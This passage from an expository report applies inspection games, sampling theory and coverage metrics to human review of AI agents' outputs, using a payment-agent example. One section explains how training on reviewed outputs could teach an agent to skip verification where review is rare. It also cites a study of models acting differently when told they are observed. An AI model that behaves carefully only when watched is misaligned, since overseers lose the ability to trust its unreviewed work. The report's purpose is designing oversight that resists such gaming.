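| Equal chances | 66.7 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 35.6 |
| Chances proportional to value | 37.5 | 34.4 | 9.4 | 27.1 |
| Two-thirds, one-third, zero | 33.3 | 33.3 | 10 | 25.6 |

If errors strike at random, staff should always check the largest item. An attacker who knows this will corrupt the unchecked 50 item every time. The plan in the last row limits the average loss to 33.3 whatever the attacker does, and staff can follow it by rolling a die each time. If the errors turn out to be random, the average loss under this plan is 5.6 higher than if staff always checked the largest item.

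The best plan makes the two larger items equally attractive. If one of them offered the attacker more than the other, staff could lower the worst loss by moving some of their checking to it. They ignore the smallest item because the attacker would gain only 10 from it even if nobody ever checked it. (A floor rate would still make sense if the 10 might be a wrong estimate.)

Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013), in *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, solve the general case. When the attacker gains what the company loses and a check always prevents the loss, the best plan covers the *k* most valuable items and equalises the average loss on them at

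(*k* − *B*) / (1/*v*<sub>1</sub> + … + 1/*v<sub>k</sub>*)

where *B* is the number of checks and *v* is the value of each item. In the example, this is (2 − 1) / (1/100 + 1/50), or 33.3. The smallest item is worth checking only once the budget exceeds an average of 1.7 checks, enough to bring the loss on the other two down to 10. With two checks, staff would cover all three items and limit the loss to 7.7.

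The attacker also has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the attacker picks the 50 item two-thirds of the time and the 100 item one-third of the time. Staff check the 100 item twice as often, so they would catch equally many attacks on each. Anyone looking only at the raw findings would miss that the 50 item attracts twice as many attacks.

More checking can increase the company's losses if the attacker and the company value items differently. Suppose a thief would gain 100 from one item and 90 from another, while the company would lose 100 and 1,000. As long as staff check the first item less than 10% of the time and never check the second, the thief always prefers the first, and the company loses at least 90 on average. With a slightly larger budget, staff could check the first item often enough to make it less attractive than the second. In the new equilibrium, the thief attacks the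 second item one time in 11, and the company's average loss rises to about 173. The company can avoid this by committing in advance to a plan that leaves the first item slightly more attractive.

### Many small items attacked together

An attacker may be able to corrupt several items at once. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) models this by letting the attacker hit several targets and adding up the losses. The smallest items may then need the most attention.

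Suppose there are 20 items worth 10 each, instead of one, and that finding one corrupted item exposes the whole attack in time to stop it. If the attacker must corrupt all 20 or none, the batch works like a single item worth 200. Staff should then check a random item from the batch two-thirds of the time and the item worth 100 one-third of the time, leaving the item worth 50 unchecked. This limits the average loss to 66.7.

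But the attacker might corrupt only 15 of the 20. A check on the batch would then miss the attack a quarter of the time, and the average loss would rise to 75. Because the attack could be any size, the best staff can do is check the batch about 71% of the time, which limits the average loss to about 71.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does a similar calculation when it checks whether countries have diverted nuclear material from declared uses. According to *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations For IAEA Safeguards*, analysts calculate the chance of detecting a diversion in a range of scenarios, from a large amount missing from a few items to a small amount missing from each of many, and report the lowest chance.

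All this depends on whether finding one bad item exposes the rest. If staff could save only the item they checked, an attack on the whole batch would cost at least 190 under any plan that checks one item. The company would need a different kind of protection, such as a limit on how many small payments can go to one recipient.

### Spreading checks over time

Staff who use up their checks early leave the rest of the period unchecked. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and faces someone who can see when each inspection happens.

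Suppose staff can make one inspection in four weeks, and a fraudster is planning one theft. If staff inspect in the week of the theft, they catch the fraudster, who loses as much as a successful theft would have gained. Under the best plan, staff inspect with probability one-fifth in the first week. If they still have the inspection, the probability rises to one-quarter in the second week and one-third in the third, and they always use it in the fourth. Overall, the chance of inspection is 20% in each of the first three weeks and 40% in the last.

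If staff commit to this plan, the fraudster will wait until the inspection is over. There is a 60% chance that the inspection happens before the final week, which leaves time for a theft. One inspection can't prevent every theft, but fixing it in the first week would always leave three weeks unprotected.

Staff can follow the plan without knowing whether they have already missed a theft, because the right chance of inspection depends only on how many weeks and inspections are left and on the size of the penalty.

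### Searching for one hidden wrongdoer

In the games above, the attacker chooses a target after learning the plan. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, William Press instead considers how to find a wrongdoer who is already in a group, through checks such as airport screening. The inspectors have an estimate of how suspicious each person is but keep no record of whom they have cleared.

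Suppose one suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty and 25 others have a 2% chance each. If inspectors pick people in proportion to suspicion, half of all checks go to the main suspect. When that person is guilty, the search takes two checks on average. When someone else is guilty, each check has only a 2% chance of picking the right person, so the search takes 50 on average. The overall average is 26 checks, the same as if inspectors picked people uniformly at random.

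Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, set out the mathematics. If person *i* is guilty and each check picks that person with probability *q<sub>i</sub>*, the search takes an average of 1/*q<sub>i</sub>* checks. With *p<sub>i</sub>* as the probability that person *i* is guilty, the overall average is

Σ *p<sub>i</sub>*/*q<sub>i</sub>*

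If every *q<sub>i</sub>* equals *p<sub>i</sub>*, each term is 1 and the sum is *N*, the number of people. The sum is also *N* if every *q<sub>i</sub>* is 1/*N*. Proportional sampling therefore ties with uniform sampling, whatever the suspicions are.

Increasing *q<sub>i</sub>* slightly shortens the average search by *p<sub>i</sub>*/*q<sub>i</sub>*² per unit of increase. At the best plan, this gain must be the same for everyone, since otherwise inspectors could shorten the search by moving a small amount of checking from someone with a smaller gain to someone with a larger one. So *q<sub>i</sub>* must be proportional to the square root of *p<sub>i</sub>*.

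| Method | Chance that a check picks the main suspect | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 3.8% | 26 |
| In proportion to suspicion | 50% | 26 |
| In proportion to the square root of suspicion | 16.7% | 18 |
| In order of suspicion, with a record of who is cleared | Checked first | 7.5 |

The main suspect is 25 times as suspicious as each of the others but gets only five times as many checks. Proportional sampling would waste effort by repeatedly checking the same person when that person is innocent.

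Inspectors who have a record of past checks can simply work down the list. A company can usually record which agents or accounts it has investigated, so it will seldom need the square-root rule.

The order changes if inspectors can miss the wrongdoer. Each clean check then lowers suspicion without removing it, and inspectors should always check the person they are most likely to catch next. If they recognise a guilty person in half of checks, they should check the main suspect five times before checking anyone else. This assumes that the checks are independent, but a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise a flaw will miss it all five times.

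Hoogstrate and Klaassen also point out that people who often pass through checkpoints should face a lower chance of inspection on each visit. Similarly, if two AI agents are equally suspicious but one produces ten times as many outputs, reviewers who want to check both agents equally often should sample the more prolific agent's outputs at a tenth of the other's rate.

The square-root rule applies only if the wrongdoer keeps coming back until caught. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects that a terrorist needs to board a plane only once, so inspectors should minimise the chance of escape instead of the average length of the search. In Meng's example, one of 880 passengers is a terrorist, and inspectors can search 220.

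| Passengers | Chance that each is the terrorist |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1% |
| 200 | 0.25% |
| 640 | 0.016% |

The terrorist escapes 15% of the time if inspectors search the 220 most suspicious passengers, 34% under the square-root rule, and 75% under uniform sampling.

An AI output that can cause harm as soon as it is released resembles Meng's case, so reviewers should check the riskiest outputs first. A faulty agent that keeps working for months is closer to Press's case, although the harm it does before reviewers catch it matters as well as the number of checks they make.

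Both calculations also assume that the suspicions are fixed. Meng notes that terrorists may game any plan that does not treat everyone equally, a weakness that customs' cargo targeting shares. If attackers can recruit people whom inspectors consider harmless, the probabilities change, and inspectors need to model the problem as an inspection game instead.

### Systems trained on reviewed outputs

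An AI system may adapt to a review plan even if it has no information about the plan. Developers often train a model by rewarding outputs that score well. If the scores depend on human review, they reflect errors only in the outputs that people reviewed.

The earlier plan checks all of the $100,000 payments, 12.7% of the $2,000 ones and 0.32% of the $50 ones. An agent might gain one point for the time it saves by not verifying a supplier's bank details, and lose 20 points if a reviewer notices. If developers treat every unreviewed payment as a success, the average penalty for skipping verification would be 20 points on a $100,000 payment, about 2.5 on a $2,000 one and 0.06 on a $50 one. Training would then favour verifying the two larger groups and skipping verification for the $50 payments. To learn this, the agent needs only to distinguish between the amounts, which are part of its input.

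Random selection limits this effect. If nothing in a payment indicates whether a reviewer will pick it, the agent cannot learn to be careful only with the reviewed payments in a group. But it can still learn that payments in one group rarely bring a penalty.

Developers could correct the incentive by dividing each penalty by the payment's inclusion probability, as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does with errors. The penalty for an error in a small payment would then be about 6,200 points, but it would apply to only one in 310 such errors, so the average penalty per error would be 20 points in every group. However, such large, rare penalties could make training unstable, and weighting cannot correct the incentive in a group that nobody reviews.

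Leaving unreviewed payments out of training would avoid rewarding the agent for skipping the step. However, only 29 of the 200 reviewed payments are small, so the agent would get little practice with them. The care it learned on large payments may or may not carry over to small ones.

Experienced professionals respond to inspection in a similar way. In *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions*, Detzen, Gold and Wright asked 182 auditors to plan their work and varied how likely regulators were to inspect a given account. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, the auditors planned more hours for accounts they expected regulators to inspect and fewer for others, even when the risk of misstatement was the same. These auditors knew about the inspections and could reason about them, so the experiment does not show that training would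 have the same effect on a model.

The GPT-4o update is closer to the mechanism, because a reward based on users' ratings probably made the model more flattering, but it did not involve reviewing different kinds of output at different rates.

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) tests whether language models respond to statements about monitoring. The researchers told some AI agents that people at a university were observing and evaluating them, and others that nobody was. Another condition tests whether AI monitoring has a weaker effect than human monitoring. A difference between the groups would show that behaviour depends on what the prompt says about observation, but not that training on reviewed outputs caused this dependence.

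A more direct experiment would train copies of the same model under different review plans, then compare their error rates on every kind of output. A company can more simply compare error rates before and after each round of training, using random samples whose results never enter the training data. Telling a 4% error rate from a 2% one requires about 1,140 checks per sample, which would take 39 weeks at 29 small payments a week, so the company would have to temporarily check more payments each week.

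## Counting coverage by item or by consequence

An organisation that reviews part of its AI work has to tell managers, customers or regulators how much it reviewed. The same week of checking can be reported as 2%, 21% or 72% coverage, depending on what the organisation counts.

### Three figures for the same 200 checks

Suppose an AI system produces *N* items and staff review *n* of them. If *L<sub>i</sub>* is the stakes of item *i* and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that it is wrong, then

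item coverage = *n* / *N*

value coverage = Σ<sub>reviewed</sub> *L<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>all</sub> *L<sub>i</sub>*

risk coverage = Σ<sub>reviewed</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>L<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>all</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>L<sub>i</sub>*

unreviewed risk = Σ<sub>not reviewed</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>L<sub>i</sub>*

The first three are shares, while unreviewed risk is an amount, such as a number of dollars.

Value coverage and risk coverage are equal if every item is equally likely to be wrong. But suppose the payment agent has become more careful with the $100,000 payments, which staff always review, and now gets only 0.1% of them wrong, while its error rate for the other payments is still 2%.

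| Payment | Error rate | Expected loss | Number reviewed | Expected loss in reviewed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2% | $9,000 | 0 | $0 |
| $2,000 | 2% | $38,000 | 150 | $6,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | $5,000 | 50 | $5,000 |
| All | | $52,000 | 200 | $11,000 |

Item coverage is 2% and value coverage is 72%, as before, but risk coverage is only 21%. The unreviewed risk is $41,000.

Staff chose their 200 checks well. The expected loss is $100 for a large payment, $40 for a middle one and $1 for a small one, so no other 200 checks would cover more risk. But 200 checks are too few. Reviewing the other 800 middle payments would raise risk coverage to 83%, which a manager who looked only at the 72% might not expect.

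Calculating risk coverage requires error rates that staff may not know. After one week in which all 50 large payments were correct, they could say only that the error rate for large payments was probably below 6%. Risk coverage could then be from 13% to 88%. After a year without an error in a large payment, the range would narrow to 13% to 22%. Value coverage needs no error rates, which makes it more practical for a new agent.

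A coverage share can also stay the same while the amount of unreviewed risk changes. If both the payments and the checks doubled, risk coverage would still be 21%, but the unreviewed risk would rise to $82,000. All four formulas count a reviewed item as safe. If reviewers fix only 80% of errors, another $2,200 of expected loss remains in the payments they checked at the original volume.

### Problems with item counts

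Measuring coverage by item gives staff a reason to check whatever is quickest. If a small payment takes five minutes to review and a middle one takes twenty, staff could replace the 150 middle reviews with 600 small ones. Item coverage would rise from 2% to 6.5%, while risk coverage would fall from 21% to 11%.

Item coverage also falls as an agent produces more trivial output. If the payment agent started sending 90,000 harmless status messages a week and staff still reviewed the same payments, item coverage would drop to 0.2%, while value coverage would barely change.

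High coverage by item can be equally uninformative. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The other 27% could include all of the apparently irreversible actions or none of them, so these figures don't show whether people oversaw those actions.

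People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks tend to have higher stakes, weighting actions by stakes would lower the overall share that involved people. Anthropic had its model Claude rate the risk of each action from 1 to 10, but used the ratings to compare groups of actions, not to calculate a weighted share. It acknowledges that its averages can obscure the riskiest uses. It also cannot see reviews that customers do later in their own systems.

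Item coverage counts a glance the same as a thorough review. In a study of open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of code changes without detectable AI use, both in early 2024 and in 2026. Over that period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate. For changes with detectable AI use, the rate was down to 36% of the 2024 level. Reviewers may have been less attentive, or the code may have needed fewer comments. Value coverage would not have revealed the change either, because it also counts each item only as reviewed or not.

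### Objections to weighting by consequence

Value coverage depends on ratings that people may dispute. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the reviewers of 125 agent actions had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An organisation can allow for this disagreement by reporting value coverage as a range.

A range does not help if the harms have no common unit. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes an untested method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system. The method directs monitoring toward serious consequences, but it forms no overall risk score and does not price non-financial harms so that they can be added to financial ones. A leaked medical record and a $2,000 overpayment therefore could not go into the same total, though an organisation could still calculate separate coverage figures for money and for patient records.

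Managers can also raise value coverage by changing the ratings. If they decide that the 800 unreviewed middle payments are mostly recoverable and cut the stakes of each from $2,000 to $500, value coverage rises from 72% to 86% without any extra checks. Vague categories leave similar room for adjustment. According to GAO, US customs never clearly defined "high-risk" cargo before it replaced its inspection-rate target with measures of equipment downtime.

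Several rules would make such changes harder. *Recursive Governance* (2026) requires the head of a business line to assign each impact score and the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign it. Srivastava does not let a safeguard lower a consequence rating, so a team could not call a payment low-stakes just because someone reviews it. An organisation could also calculate coverage with both the old and the new ratings whenever it changes them.

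Item counts are easier to verify, because an auditor can count log entries and sign-offs without judging how much harm each output could do. But staff can manipulate them too. If they counted each batch of 100 small payments as one item, the week would contain 1,090 items instead of 10,000, and the same 200 checks would give an item coverage of 18%, while value coverage would stay the same. An auditor who sees one figure rise sharply while the other doesn't change should ask whether someone has changed the ratings or the definition of an item.

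One very large item can dominate value coverage. If the agent also made a single $50 million payment, staff could check only that payment and correctly report 87% coverage by value. That check would probably be the most important of the week, but nobody would have looked at the other 10,000 payments. The original 72% also includes no small payments. Reporting coverage for each stratum would reveal these gaps, and a floor rate would provide some evidence about the errors in them.

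### Counting views of harmful content

Social media companies have a similar choice when they report how much harmful content they fail to remove. They could count posts, but a post that nobody sees does little harm. Facebook (2019) instead reports *prevalence*, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules:

prevalence = Σ *C<sub>j</sub>Y<sub>j</sub>* / Σ *C<sub>j</sub>*

Here *C<sub>j</sub>* is the number of views of post *j*, and *Y<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the post breaks the rules and 0 otherwise. Suppose 10 of 1,000 posts break the rules, and the 1,000 posts have 10 million views in total. Prevalence is 0.01% if each of the ten gets 100 views, but about 10% if one of them gets a million. The share of posts that break the rules is 1% in both cases.

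Facebook estimates prevalence by sampling views and labelling the content that people saw, which is monetary unit sampling with views instead of dollars. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view.

YouTube's equivalent is the *violative view rate*, which it estimates by sampling views and sending the videos to reviewers. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* compares a video that stays up for more than 24 hours but gets 100 views with one that reaches thousands of people within a few hours. A measure of removal time would make the first look worse. The estimate fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in late 2024, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

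When violations are this rare, a random sample of views contains few of them. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest deals with this. It draws each item with a probability proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

and then weights the results to undo the unequal chances. The constant works like a floor rate. For the same number of labels, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples based on views alone. Relying too heavily on the score can backfire, though. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval nearly three times as wide, because a few items with low scores carried enormous weights.

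Pinterest uses a language model to label the samples, and people check some of its labels. False alarms matter a lot when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false alarms. An AI judge with the same false-alarm rate would roughly double the measured error rate for the $100,000 payments.

The statistics behind YouTube's rate have attracted less criticism than YouTube's use of it. Barnett (2021), a statistician Google hired to review the method, called it "thoroughly sensible" in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*. The trade site VideoNuze thought YouTube had published the rate partly to persuade Congress that no new laws were necessary. YouTube writes the rules that define a violation, and it leaves spam out of the calculation. Google acknowledges that the rate will rise if the rules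 expand to cover new kinds of content. Narrower rules could lower it without making anyone safer.

These rates also give every violating view the same weight, however harmful the content, and they do not show how exposure is distributed. Suppose each user sees 100 items a day and 0.1% of views go to violating content. One in ten users might see a single violating item, or one in 1,000 might see only violating items. Dobi and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring "user reach", the share of daily users who see at least one violating item.

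Prevalence measures the harm that gets past review, not the amount of review, so it is not a coverage figure. It includes content that reviewers wrongly cleared or reached too late, and content that nobody detected. Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022) says that prevalence is the best measure of how safe the platform is. A company could calculate something similar for its payment agent by sampling dollars after review and reporting the share that still went to the wrong place. Most AI outputs, however, have no recorded number comparable to a view count to use as the weight.

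### Current reporting on AI systems

No leading AI developer appears to publish a consequence-weighted coverage figure. The disclosures that Pistillo and colleagues used to estimate human review at Anthropic and OpenAI give numbers of transcripts and sessions. People read at most one in a million of Anthropic's transcripts, but these are transcripts that a monitor has flagged, so risk coverage should be higher than item coverage. If the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week contained all the risk, spread evenly, reading 50 of them would cover 0.05% of it. That is very little, though at least 500 times the item coverage. The true figure could be much higher if reviewers can pick out the most dangerous flagged transcripts, or lower if the monitors miss much of the risk.

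*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for companies that use AI to develop AI. Two come close to consequence-weighted reporting. One is a survey of how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, and how people oversee it. For the other, companies would randomly sample AI outputs, record what review each received, and report defects by severity. Together, these measures could show whether higher-stakes work gets more review, but not what share of the total stakes that review covered. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies may define human review differently, from a quick glance to a detailed audit.

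Official guidance does not appear to require a weighted figure either. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests limiting reviewers' workloads in each risk tier and tracking how many planted errors reviewers catch. These measures would show how well review works, which coverage figures cannot do. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do. US banking regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 but, as Srivastava notes, left generative and agentic AI out of its scope.

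### A combined report

An organisation can report more than one coverage figure. Suppose each week staff check all 50 large payments, 100 randomly chosen medium-sized ones and 50 randomly chosen small ones, and recognise every error they see. A report for a 13-week quarter might contain these figures.

| Payment | Made | Reviewed | Item coverage | Wrong payments found | Estimated loss in unreviewed payments |
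|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 117,000 | 650 | 0.6% | 13 | $116,000 |
| $2,000 | 12,350 | 1,300 | 10.5% | 26 | $442,000 |
| $100,000 | 650 | 650 | 100% | 1 | $0 |

An auditor can verify the first three columns from the company's records. The last column shows where more checks would help most, which the overall coverage figures (2% of items and 71% of value) do not show.

The value coverage should come with a range. If the harm from a wrong $100,000 payment could be half to twice its amount, and the harm from a wrong $50 payment up to ten times its amount, value coverage is between 31% and 83%. A range this wide makes it hard to compare quarters, but giving 71% alone would be misleadingly precise.

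Unlike any coverage figure, the random sample of small payments can be used to estimate errors in the payments nobody reviewed. Thirteen errors in 650 checks suggest an error rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1% to 3.4%. The estimated loss in the unreviewed small payments is therefore between about $62,000 and $198,000. Bodkin and colleagues recommend reporting random audits separately from risk-based ones.

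An organisation can still manipulate a combined report, because it chooses the strata. If it raised the boundary for large payments from $10,000 to $1 million, it could stop reviewing the $100,000 payments and still report that it checked every large one. It should therefore publish the boundaries in advance and either keep them fixed or recalculate the figures for earlier quarters when it changes them. It should also report how many planted errors reviewers caught in each stratum.
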